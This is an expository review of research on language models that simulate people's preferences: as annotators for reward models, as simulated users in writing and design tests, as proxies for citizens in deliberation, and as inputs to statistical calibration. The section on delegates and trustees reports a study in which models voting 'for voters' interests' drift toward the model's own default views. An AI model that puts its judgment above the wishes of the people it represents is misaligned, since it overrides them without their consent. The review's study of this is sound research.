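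Poor human labels don't make a simulation accurate. If an annotator's rating of a greeting is arbitrary, there may be no preference to predict. A labelling model that picks the warmer of two greetings 90% of the time would create a reward gap of 2.20 where the correct gap is zero, and its consistency would make its labels look more reliable than the human ones.

When annotators are inconsistent, developers have reason to rely less on human choices and write the principle more carefully if the labels apply a written principle, but to ask people better questions if the labels are meant to predict people's preferences. They can repeat some items to measure how often annotators give the same answer twice, and let annotators say that they have no preference. Without these measures, a developer can't tell whether a disagreement between model and annotator is the model's mistake.

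### Which tests bear on the labels

When labels from a language model are used to predict people's preferences, the most direct test is how often they match people's choices on the same kind of comparison. Developers can estimate this agreement rate from a random sample of response pairs. They have to ask the people the labels are meant to represent, compare the rate with that of a simple rule such as always picking the longer response, and report it separately for each group.

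Matching the percentage of people who prefer each answer matters as much as matching the majority's choice. Among pairs where the model favours A with 90% probability, people should choose A about 90% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the model's agreement rate is still the best that any single answer could achieve, but the reward gap is five times too large. The human answers used to detect this error can also help correct it.

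Having people judge the trained assistant can reveal problems that no set of labelled pairs contains, such as a pleasant phrase that becomes irritating when it appears in every reply. It is also a better test of labels based on a principle than checking their agreement with human choices, because such labels may improve on those choices by disagreeing with them. The evaluators should be people other than the annotators and should judge by the standard the developer cares about. Otherwise, the result may depend on a change of instructions, as it partly did for Constitutional AI.

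*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) used a similar check outside AI training. A model scored how well 968 people comforted a simulated person in distress, using six written criteria such as whether they gave unwanted advice. Independent raters then chose the more empathic of two conversations, and their choices agreed with the improvements the model had measured. The model's scores alone would only have shown that people had learned to satisfy the criteria.

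## Simulated users in tests of writing and design preferences

Developers also use simulated people to test finished products. A language model plays the customer, corrects a draft or picks one of several designs, and the developer uses its responses to predict what users will want. In two 2026 studies, researchers compared such predictions with what people did on the same task.

### Learning a writing style from edits

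PRELUDE measures how well a writing assistant learns a user's taste from the user's corrections. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had an assistant summarise documents or turn notes into emails. The user then edited each draft. They scored the assistant by the smallest number of words or word pieces that had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the edited version. This number should fall if the assistant learns what the user likes.

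GPT-4 simulated the user, with a hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages. It first judged whether the draft satisfied the preference, and rewrote it only if it did not. Without that first step, it edited every draft, including those that were already fine. Every assistant in the comparison also used GPT-4.

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version with simulated users and then with people. GPT-4o wrote the summaries in both experiments and played the user in the first. Each user had to make summaries of Wikipedia articles suitable for one audience, such as young children watching TV or busy managers. The researchers compared two ways of learning from edits with a baseline that ignored them:

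| Method | GPT-4o as the user (20 articles) | People (10 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the edits | Baseline | No significant improvement (9 people) |
| Show the model the last five edits | Better than the baseline after one edit | No significant improvement (13 people) |
| Keep a written list of inferred preferences | Better than the baseline after one edit | Significant improvement (8 people) |

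Taken at face value, the human results matched half of the simulated ranking. But Gröner and Chiou don't trust the improvement in the last row, because everyone in that group seemed to have just cut sentences, and the method's longer loading times may have caused the participants who cared most about the task to drop out. They conclude that neither method helped people, which contradicts the simulation.

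The human sample is too small to establish that. Of 76 recruits, 64 finished, and 30 remained after the researchers removed those who had rushed or left the first summary unchanged. A moderate benefit could easily go undetected in groups of 8 to 13. The two experiments also used different tests. The simulated experiment made a comparison with the baseline, while the human one compared each group's first summary with its last.

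The edits differed more clearly. Summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or word pieces) after GPT-4o revised them and 88 after people did. GPT-4o's revisions were also more extreme and more consistent in style, which probably made its preferences easier to infer. Both methods needed only one example and didn't improve over the remaining articles.

### People who settle for an adequate text

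Many participants made the smallest acceptable change, which psychologists call satisficing. The instruction not to spend too long on each summary encouraged this. But people using a writing assistant at work are often in a hurry too, so a simulated user with unlimited patience isn't necessarily a better guide to real use.

A simple rule shows what satisficing does to the record. Suppose that a person makes an edit only if

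improvement from the edit > effort of making it

A user who would prefer a friendlier tone will leave a draft alone if rewriting it takes more effort than the change is worth to them. An unedited draft therefore shows only that no available edit was worth the effort. A simulated user spends no effort on editing and would rewrite the draft for any improvement. Deleting a sentence is also easier than rephrasing it, so a person who dislikes a sentence's tone may just delete it, and the assistant may then wrongly learn that they want shorter texts.

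Something similar happened with a participant who was asked to write an exciting, fun text for children's television. The participant mostly shortened the summary, and GPT-4o inferred a preference for brevity, a "straightforward and factual tone" and no imagery, which would have made the text duller if an assistant had followed it.

People had also rated each draft's suitability for its audience before editing it. This rating correlated at only 0.37 with the similarity of the edited text to the draft, so how much people changed a draft is a fairly weak indicator of how suitable they thought it was.

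### When one model plays both the user and the system

In the simulation, GPT-4o was both the user and the system learning that user's preferences, so an error they share looks like success in the test. For example, a system that learned to write 157-token summaries for children would have satisfied the average simulated user, but its summaries would have been about 70 tokens longer than the ones people settled on.

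The general problem can be written as a subtraction. Suppose the system's text is off by s from what people want, and the simulated user's taste is off by u. People see an error of s, but the simulated user sees s − u. If the errors average zero, have typical sizes S and U, and correlate at ρ, then

average squared error in the simulation = S² + U² − 2ρSU

In this invented comparison, U is 1:

| System | Squared error for people | Correlation with the simulated user's errors | Squared error in the simulation |
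|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the simulated user | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Different family | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The second system is twice as good for people, yet it looks three times worse in the simulation.

Related models seem to share tastes. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how far a judge model favoured systems trained on another model's output. The average was 8.9% when the two models came from the same series and 2.8% when they came from different ones.

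Using the same model on both sides doesn't always give the highest score, however. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as a customer-service agent for an online shop and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.8% of tasks with GPT-4o as the customer and in 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But success in this test depends mainly on whether the agent makes the right changes to a database, so a shared taste in writing has much less influence than it does when the user judges the text.

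Simulated customers from any model family can also be too easy to serve. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators using the same agent for 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators gave complete information early and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so it succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated the agent more highly than people did. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic customers.

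Gröner and Chiou used only one model, so their results can't separate shared errors from other ways in which GPT-4o differs from people. To separate them, researchers would have to test systems from several model families with simulated users from each family, and have people judge the same systems. If systems scored best with simulated users from their own family but people didn't share those preferences, shared errors would be the likely cause.

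### A correct ranking without correct choices

Simulated users can rank systems correctly and still fail to predict individuals' choices. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) brought back 530 people who had contributed to the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of the Llama model and ranked them. One was the ordinary model, one had a description of the user in its prompt, one was fine-tuned on all PRISM participants' choices, and one was also adapted to the individual. GPT-4o then simulated each participant from their demographics, values and stated wishes for AI.

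Across the four models, simulated and human popularity correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. With only four points, this mostly reflects that the two fine-tuned models were more popular than the other two with both simulated and human users. When GPT-4o judged transcripts of the human conversations, it reversed the order of the two fine-tuned models. A developer deciding whether to add individual adaptation would need to get that order right.

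The length of the replies could explain much of this success. The fine-tuned models wrote the longest first replies and the model with the user description wrote the shortest, so ranking the models by length nearly matches the human ranking. People and simulated users favoured longer replies to a similar degree.

The individual results were much weaker:

| Prediction of a person's favourite model | Correct |
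|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| The most popular model, every time (calculated from the study's odds ratios) | About 33% |
| GPT-4o after holding its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings, compared with their ranking | 68.8% |

When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it did no better than always picking the most popular model. It also ranked the first model listed as best in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so this bias affected all the models equally and distorted the overall ranking little, but it would still make many individual preference labels wrong.

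The last row shows that people's own judgments changed with the question they were asked, even within a few minutes. Their behaviour matched their stated preferences still less, since the model they wrote to first or most was the one they said they preferred only about 30 to 39% of the time.

### Choosing between designs

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used 29 preference tests that organisations had run for their own purposes on UXtweak, an online research platform. In 78 tasks, 2,073 participants chose between designs, including app and website layouts, notifications, illustrations and copy. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 received the same images and instructions.

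In the main set-up, GPT-4.1 received a description of the whole audience and produced its answers in batches of 20. In another, it answered as one person at a time. The researchers compared the votes using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

distance = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

Here P and Q are the human and simulated shares for each design, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the distance runs from 0 for identical votes to 1 for votes with no design in common. Votes of 70–30 and 50–50 are 0.17 apart.

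| Who chose | Tasks where the vote differed significantly from people's | Average distance from people | Evenness of the vote (1 = equal shares) | Two-design vote with that evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 0.86 | 72–28 |
| GPT-4.1 as a whole audience | 44% | 0.17 | 0.93 | 65–35 |
| GPT-4.1 as one person at a time | 91% | 0.45 | 0.28 | 95–5 |

Some of the 0.17 is due to chance. The tests had about 71 participants on average, and two random samples of that size from the same population would typically be 0.06 apart with two designs and 0.09 apart with three. Because the samples were so small, the lack of a significant difference in the other 56% of tasks doesn't show that the votes matched.

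The two ways of prompting GPT-4.1 led to opposite errors. When it simulated a whole audience, it usually made the designs seem closer in popularity than they were, which might lead a team to think the choice hardly matters. When it simulated one person at a time, it nearly always picked the same design, much like the digital twins in Pew's polls.

Designers mostly want to know which design wins, and GPT-4.1 identified the winner in 53% of tasks. If most tests offered two or three designs, guessing would probably have been right in a third to a half of tasks. GPT-5.2 identified the winner in 65%, but with 78 tasks the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

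Giving the simulated users detailed personas made almost no difference. The personas included demographics, personality traits and whatever else the original study had recorded about its audience. The simulated votes differed significantly from the human ones in 44% of tasks with these personas and 46% with featureless ones. As with the digital twins, a persona can't help much if it contains nothing relevant to the choice. Making the model's output less random didn't help either.

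Even when the models chose the same design as people, their stated reasons were often wrong. People tended to mention specific differences between the options, such as the placement of an element, or how a design made them feel. GPT often praised general qualities such as clarity, or the visibility of a button that was identical in every option. It never said it disliked all the designs, and it accepted odd wording that people complained about. With complex designs such as dashboards, it often focused on one irrelevant detail. A team that acted on these reasons could keep a feature that had nothing to do with the design's popularity.

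All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which has a commercial interest in research with human participants, but they declare no competing interests. The organisations' data are private, so outsiders can't check the results directly.

### Home buyers and the right baseline

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) tested whether a model could match individual participants' choices, which neither design set-up tried to do. About 100 people who knew Chicago's housing market each compared ten pairs of descriptions of homes for sale. GPT-4o-mini saw some of a participant's choices, along with the comments explaining them, and predicted the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yang considers this accuracy useful for preliminary checks but too low to replace human evaluation.

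A baseline of 50% is also too low, because some kinds of description were much more popular than others. Yang's own AI system wrote some of them and estate agents wrote others. The popularity ratings imply that a rule that always picked the AI system's description over an agent's would match buyers' choices about 89% of the time, without using any information about the buyer. Yang doesn't report how such a rule would have done over all pairs, so it's unclear whether GPT-4o-mini learned anything about individual buyers.

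GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was above 50% for 79.2% of buyers, but that figure also needs a baseline, because with so few predictions per buyer, random guessing would exceed 50% for a large minority of them.

Over half of the errors had no clear explanation. Among the rest, the model sometimes favoured the longer description, and buyers sometimes chose against the preferences they had stated at the start. Other buyers commented that the two descriptions made no difference to them but still voted confidently for one, and no simulation could be expected to predict those votes.

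## Language models as representatives of citizens and stakeholders

Some researchers propose having a language model speak or vote in a group decision in place of someone who is absent. This is a more direct role than simulating users to test a web page, where, if the simulation is wrong, the designer can still ask real people before choosing a page. A proxy has to represent a particular person accurately, which even simulations built from long interviews do only partly. It also needs that person's permission, however accurate it is.

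### Three proposals

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues trained language models to stand in for people in a written discussion (*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, 2025; first presented at a workshop in 2023). Their data came from 2,290 people in the UK, who discussed divisive political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, a mediator model drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The models trained to stand in for people wrote only the criticisms.

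Jarrett and colleagues argue that a proxy needn't reproduce a person's words, as long as the group ends up where it would have ended up anyway:

representation error = difference between E[payoff | people take part] and E[payoff | proxies take part]

The payoff is how much each participant agrees with the final statement. The error is the largest difference in payoff across a set of decision procedures, so a good proxy has to work in all of them.

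The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,828 participants and tested them on the other 462, with new questions. Agreement with the revised statement clearly fell when criticisms from models that had not been fine-tuned replaced people's own, but it fell little or not at all when the criticisms came from the fine-tuned models. However, the researchers estimated agreement with another language model instead of asking the participants. The proxies also had a fairly easy task, since each received its participant's own opinion on the question.

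Judging proxies by outcomes can hide how poorly they represent people with unusual views. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that their mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms. With such a mediator, a proxy for someone with an unusual view scores well whatever it writes, because the real person would not have influenced the outcome either.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used language models to predict people's choices between policies. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six models on data from half of the volunteers, then used them to predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political orientation.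 Llama 2 predicted 77% of the choices correctly, and the next best model 70%.

Gudiño and colleagues compared the models with a rule that always picks the proposal from the candidate on the person's own side. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65 to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction. So the models had learned something beyond party loyalty, but possibly only which of the 67 proposals were generally popular. Changing the personal details given to the models made little difference to their estimates of the whole group's preferences, which fits this explanation. A comparison with a rule that always picks the more popular proposal would show whether the models had learned more than general popularity.

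In the third proposal, people help make their own proxies. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. The agent needs no training on past decisions. It joins discussions and writes opinions from its notes, usually without asking the user first. Agents can propose consensus statements, and a voting rule picks a winner based on how all the agents rank them. Users can read, edit or withdraw whatever their agent has written.

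At the time of the study, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a discussion were, but not how well they matched the users' own views. On their scale, where 1 means practically the same text, opinions written from notes alone averaged 0.745, and those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. These results suggest that agents fill gaps in their notes with the model's usual answer. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who completed one may already have had more distinctive views. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

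### Wrong votes and right outcomes

A group decision can be right even if many proxies vote wrongly. Suppose a hospital wants to replace most check-ups with video calls and lets 100 patients decide. Of these patients, 70 live nearby and 30 live far away.

| Who votes | In favour, nearby (of 70) | In favour, far away (of 30) | Total in favour | Wrong votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 25 | 27 | 52 | | Passes |
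| Proxies whose errors cancel | 25 | 27 | 52 | 46 | Passes |
| Proxies with errors in one group | 25 | 22 | 47 | 5 | Fails |

In the second row, the proxies of 23 supporters vote against the plan and those of 23 opponents vote for it. Nearly half of the votes are wrong, but the total is exactly right. In the last row, 95% of the votes are correct, but all five errors turn a distant supporter into an opponent, and the plan fails. The total depends only on the balance of the errors:

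proxy votes in favour = real votes in favour − supporters misrepresented + opponents misrepresented

The proxies in the second row are perfect representatives by Jarrett and colleagues' standard if only this vote matters. They would fail that standard if the hospital also used the votes to decide who gets video calls first.

A model's errors could plausibly lean one way within a group, because the same model usually answers for everybody and can get many people's preferences wrong in the same way. All six of Gudiño and colleagues' models were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education, even after the researchers balanced the training data. Lower accuracy doesn't by itself reverse a result, so anyone checking proxies needs to count the errors in each direction within each group.

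### A simulated deliberation and a real one

In a deliberative poll, citizens answer a survey, learn about both sides of an issue, discuss it and answer again. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models can reproduce this. It used six models, including GPT-6-sol, with reasoning switched off.

They first checked whether simulated citizens' opinions matched those of real citizens before any discussion. On eight policy questions from Korean national surveys, the shares of 640 simulated Koreans choosing each answer differed from the human shares by 23 to 31 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Predicting an even split on every question would have been off by about 9 points, judging from the published shares. When two demographic groups differed in the human surveys, GPT-6-sol got the direction of the difference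 right in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51.

Jang and colleagues put simulated citizens in groups of six, three on each side, for three rounds of discussion, and privately surveyed each one before the discussion and after every round. The discussions looked convincing. Between 35 and 50% of GPT-6-sol's simulated citizens changed sides, and by the last round nearly every contribution responded to an earlier one.

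To find out whether the others' arguments had caused the changes, the researchers had the same simulated citizens write their contributions without seeing anyone else's. In five of the six models, the groups' average final position was nearly the same as it had been with discussion, so most of the movement didn't require a discussion. The movement also depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added a single line reminding GPT-6-sol's simulated citizens of their starting position, hardly any of them changed sides.

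The last test used a real 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated citizens from the records of people who had answered the first survey. They selected the records to match the panel's mix of initial opinions, sex and age. The prompts gave each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but in the main test they omitted the person's initial opinion. The simulated citizens answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then discussed the issue in 83 groups of six.

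The table shows the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side:

| Stage | Real panel | Range of the six models | GPT-6-luna | Qwen-3.8-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0 | 29–89 | 69.5 | 89.0 |
| After information | 59.3 | 34–63 | 63.3 | 61.4 |
| After discussion | 59.2 | 31–49 | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| After writing alone instead | | 28–49 | 47.6 | 48.6 |
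| After discussion, with the person's real first answer in the prompt | | 43–54 | 52.8 | 52.8 |

The real panel recommended resuming construction. After discussion, all six simulations had a majority for halting it.

Models that matched the panel well at one stage did not match it at the next. One model started at 51% support, not significantly different from the panel, but fell to 35% after reading the summaries, while the panel's support rose slightly. GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash started too high, fell close to the panel's level after the information stage, and then fell well below it after the discussion. Supplying people's real first answers brought the final figures closer to the panel's, mostly because the simulated citizens took whichever side the prompt gave them.

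As in many of the experiments, the models predicted the direction of differences better than they predicted levels. When support in the real first survey differed by more than five points between two groups, the models usually identified the group that was more in favor of resuming. Their average error in a group's level of support was still 10 to 32 points.

All six models could name the panel's recommendation when asked directly, but this didn't explain the mismatch. Giving the plant a fictional name moved no model more than two points closer to the panel.

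The simulated citizens also gave unusual weight to their own words. Jang and colleagues showed them an argument against their current position and varied only its supposed source. When the prompt presented the argument as their own earlier statement, 81 to 93% switched sides. In every model, fewer switched when the argument came from another participant than when it had no source, even though a real discussion is supposed to influence people through what others say.

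A fuller simulation might do better, because the real session lasted three days and included experts, moderators and questions, while each summary was only about 340 Korean characters long. The panel's total also hardly moved during the session, so a forecast of no change would have been almost perfect. People may still have switched in both directions, but the committee released no individual answers from the later surveys, so Jang and colleagues couldn't compare individual changes.

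The researchers conclude that producing a reasoned discussion, representing a population's opinions, and changing opinions through interaction are separate abilities. They suggest using simulated discussions to collect arguments for people to consider. Simulations could serve this purpose without producing accurate opinion percentages, as long as their arguments reflect those that people would raise. The researchers had no human data to test whether they do.

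### Wishes or interests

All of these tests measure whether a proxy does what the person would have done. Political theorists have long disputed whether that is the right standard for a representative. A delegate votes as the people they represent would wish, while a trustee votes for what they judge best for those people. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four GPT and Claude models vote in both roles on behalf of 100 fictional American voters.

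As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored how well off the voter would be after a "yes" and after a "no" in each of six five-year periods. The total for each option was

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

where u₀ is the score for the first five years and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The option with the higher total got the vote. Suppose that "yes" scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each later one, while "no" scores 55 throughout. At α = 0, only the first period counts and the trustee votes "no". At α = 1, "yes" wins by 340 to 330. Another version of the test used just one short-term and one long-term score.

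On contested policies, such as the minimum wage or immigration, trustees who gave most weight to the long term moved towards the model's default vote, the one it gave when it wasn't acting for anybody. The share of votes that agreed with the default rose from between 57 and 65% to between 72 and 83%, depending on the model. The shift was very uneven:

| Fictional voters | Delegate agrees with model's default | Long-term trustee agrees with it |
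|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, the trustees generally moved towards the experts. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between better-informed votes and bias. But every model's default already matched the experts on those topics, so a general drift towards the default could explain both, even if the trustees had no insight into voters' interests. Testing the trustees on policies where experts agree but the model's default is wrong would show whether they move towards the experts or towards the default.

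The voters were also fictional, so nobody could say whether they would have accepted the trustee's judgment. Preference labels involve the same choice, because a label can record either the answer a user would pick or the answer that would serve them better. The second kind of label, like one based on a written principle, can't be checked against users' choices, so a developer needs some other reason to trust it.

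### Trust that comes from taking part

Letting people build and correct their own proxy looks like a good safeguard against both kinds of error. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the UK for decisions about home energy use. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from their survey answers. In an interview of about an hour, each person corrected the description, compared the agent's answers with their own on three scenarios, and refined the description further where the answers differed. The person and the agent then separately answered questions about new scenarios.

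Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one agreed somewhat and one strongly disagreed. The new answers matched much less consistently. Some people and their agents always leaned the same way, while others almost never did. People sometimes chose a neutral option, but the agents never did. One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on this proposal, the agent was in favour and the person against.

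Fell suggests several reasons for the high ratings. Participants had mostly seen their agent corrected until it gave a good answer, and they never saw how it did on the new scenarios. The descriptions were flattering, and people readily accept general statements about themselves as specific to them. Participants may also have been fond of the agent because they had helped to make it. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds, which accounts for part of the agreement. Fell calls this combination an "overtrust engine".

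The study can't show that taking part caused the trust, because it had no comparison group of people rating agents they had not helped to build. Some mismatches may also reflect people's unsettled views on an unfamiliar subject. The agents' uniformity is harder to explain away, and participants could not have noticed that the agents gave nearly the same answers, because each person saw only their own.

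This matters for HABERMOLT, which relies on its users to catch mistakes. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Corrections also mainly affected what agents said later, since changing an agent's notes did not change what it had already said in similar discussions. An independent test on new questions, with the results shown to the user, would be a better basis for trust than a lack of complaints or a pleasant interview.

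### Accuracy and authority

Even if a proxy predicted people's decisions perfectly, the people would not have made those decisions. Nobody takes office because a forecaster knows how every citizen will vote. Similarly, patients have not accepted a new hospital rule just because a proxy correctly predicts that they would.

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, make a broader argument of this kind about research and AI development. They reviewed 16 papers and products that proposed or tested replacing human participants with AI. They accept that better models might overcome faults such as false statements, outdated attitudes and poor coverage of minority views. Their deeper objection is that participants do more than supply information. They can also withhold data, drop out, express discontent or report misconduct to the press. If a model replaces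 them, these powers pass to the developers who control it. Agnew and colleagues find this especially troubling when the simulated people belong to groups that researchers have historically excluded or exploited. People may be willing to give up their part in the process, but someone should ask them first.

The argument is strongest where taking part gives people real influence. Annotators paid per comparison can refuse a task but have little say in what the developer does with their labels, so replacing them takes away less power than replacing members of a citizens' panel. Using a simulation only to help choose questions for a later survey takes away almost no power.

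A defender of proxies can reply that many people have no say now. Consultations tend to miss people who lack the time to take part directly, and Low and colleagues hope that delegation could extend participation to them and to people who lack access. Without a proxy, these people may not be heard at all. Elected representatives also speak for people who have never told them their views.

But the people who most need a proxy are often the hardest to represent. HABERMOLT needs a user who will sit through an interview and read the results. Without the interview, the model has to rely on demographics, which are a poor guide to an individual's views. Pew's twins did especially badly for people who rarely use the internet. Gudiño and colleagues warn that models may also represent remote and offline communities poorly, because these communities contribute little to the training data.

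Consent can settle part of the dispute. All of Fell's participants initially preferred an agent that advised them and acted only with their explicit permission. For later uses by researchers, companies or government, most wanted to give general consent, be told about each specific use and be able to opt out. People who accept a proxy on these terms give it some authority to represent them, but they can consent meaningfully only if they know how often it is wrong.

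People whom a consultation has not reached have not authorised a model to speak for them, so a simulation of their views can only be a forecast for others to weigh. Jarrett and colleagues similarly intend their own proxies for testing decision procedures, not as substitutes for human accountability. A forecast may well be better than ignoring a group altogether, provided that somebody has checked it against real members of that group. That check would require finding and asking at least some of the people the consultation had missed.

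## Combining a human sample with model predictions

Checking a simulation against people produces human answers to the questions being studied. Hullman and colleagues propose using these answers to measure the model's error and adjust the result, instead of only deciding whether to trust the model. They call this statistical calibration. Unlike "validate-then-simulate", it uses human answers on the target task itself.

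### Why success on one task is no guarantee for another

Hullman and colleagues rely on Ludwig and colleagues (2025), who derived two conditions for replacing human answers directly with model answers.

One condition is that the model's training data contain none of the scenarios the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Otherwise, its success on the validation tasks may only reflect memorisation. Because companies rarely publish the training data of their largest models, outsiders usually have to rely on cutoff tests like the one on GPT-4.

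The other condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying. Suppose Democrats give $52 to a charity on average and Republicans give $48. A model that guesses $2 too high for Democrats and $2 too low for Republicans has small errors, and they average zero if the groups are equally large. But it predicts a gap of $8 between the parties instead of $4. To check for such errors, researchers need the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

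Accuracy can also vary by topic. Hullman and colleagues report that in Cui and colleagues' replications, the share of main effects the models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% when studies involved socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Someone who had validated a model on the other studies would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the sensitive ones.

GPT-4's record of success across 70 survey experiments is evidence that its predictions would be useful for a similar 71st. Hullman and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning for exploratory work, but they object to treating it as a substitute for the guarantees that researchers expect from a study meant to settle a question.

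### Correcting the model's average

The best-known form of calibration is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs model answers for many cases and a calibration sample, a smaller set of cases that people have also answered:

estimate = average model answer over many cases + average of (human answer − model answer) in the calibration sample

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a response with a safety warning to one without. These figures are invented:

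| Who judged | Comparisons | Preferred the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 100,000 | 75% |
| Model | 1,000, picked at random | 73% |
| People | The same 1,000 | 58% |

The model's figure is 15 points too high in the calibration sample, so the estimate is 75 − 15 = 60%. If both of the model's figures were another 10 points higher in favour of warnings, at 85% and 83%, the estimate would still be 60%, so the method doesn't require an unbiased model.

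One can also read the calculation as 58 + (75 − 73), which starts with people's own figure and uses the model to adjust it slightly for chance variation in the sample. The 1,000 comparisons happened to include slightly fewer cases in which the model favours the warning, so people's figure is probably a little low too. Survey statisticians have made such adjustments for decades. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that the formula is algebraically the same as one from the 1970s.

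A two-point adjustment is too large if the model's answers say little about people's. A later version of the method therefore gives the adjustment a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (model's average over many cases − model's average in the calibration sample)

With λ = 0, the model has no influence. When predictions are plentiful, the best weight is

λ = r × (SD of human answers ÷ SD of model answers)

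as Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. Here r is the correlation between human and model answers. In the example, a correlation of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.22 and an estimate of 58.4%. A correlation of 0.6 gives 0.67 and 59.3%.

The result is valid only under certain conditions:

- The people in the calibration sample come from the population that the estimate is about. If they are paid annotators, the estimate describes paid annotators, even if the model was simulating users.
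- People and the model answer the same questions about the same kinds of cases.
- The researcher picks the cases for human judgment at random, or at least with known probabilities.
- Nobody has used the calibration answers to train the model or to choose its prompt. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises tuning an AI judge on separate data for this reason.

The rule about random picking is easy to break, for example if annotators choose which comparisons to judge and skip the difficult ones. Suppose the model is 5 points too high on easy comparisons and 20 points too high on difficult ones, and each kind makes up half of the total. Its average error is 12.5 points, but the annotators' sample would show only 5, so the "corrected" estimate would still be 7.5 points too high.

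### How many people the correction saves

The variance of an average is the variance of single answers divided by the number of people. A model that correlates with people's answers at r can account for a share r² of that variance. With unlimited predictions and the best weight, only the remainder depends on the human sample:

variance with the model = variance without it × (1 − r²)

so that

equivalent number of people = number of people ÷ (1 − r²)

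The table shows the effective sample size of 1,000 people when combined with model predictions at different correlations. The middle column uses the full correction (λ = 1) and the standard deviations from the warning example.

| Correlation r | Full correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 690 | 1,042 |
| 0.4 | 918 | 1,190 |
| 0.6 | 1,370 | 1,563 |
| 0.7 | 1,819 | 1,961 |

At low correlations, the full correction is worse than ignoring the model, because it adds the model's variation while removing little of the human variation. In a large sample, the best weight does no worse than ignoring the model, but a small sample may give a poor estimate of that weight.

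The number of predictions matters less than their quality. With n people and N predictions, the variance falls by a fraction r² × N ÷ (n + N). Using as many predictions as people gives half of the maximum possible reduction, and using ten times as many gives 91% of it.

In real data, adding model predictions has increased the effective size of human samples only slightly. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats people as the gold standard and model predictions as possibly informative additions. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska's team added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, the combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. This implies a correlation of about 0.35, at which even unlimited predictions would have raised the total only to about 11,420.

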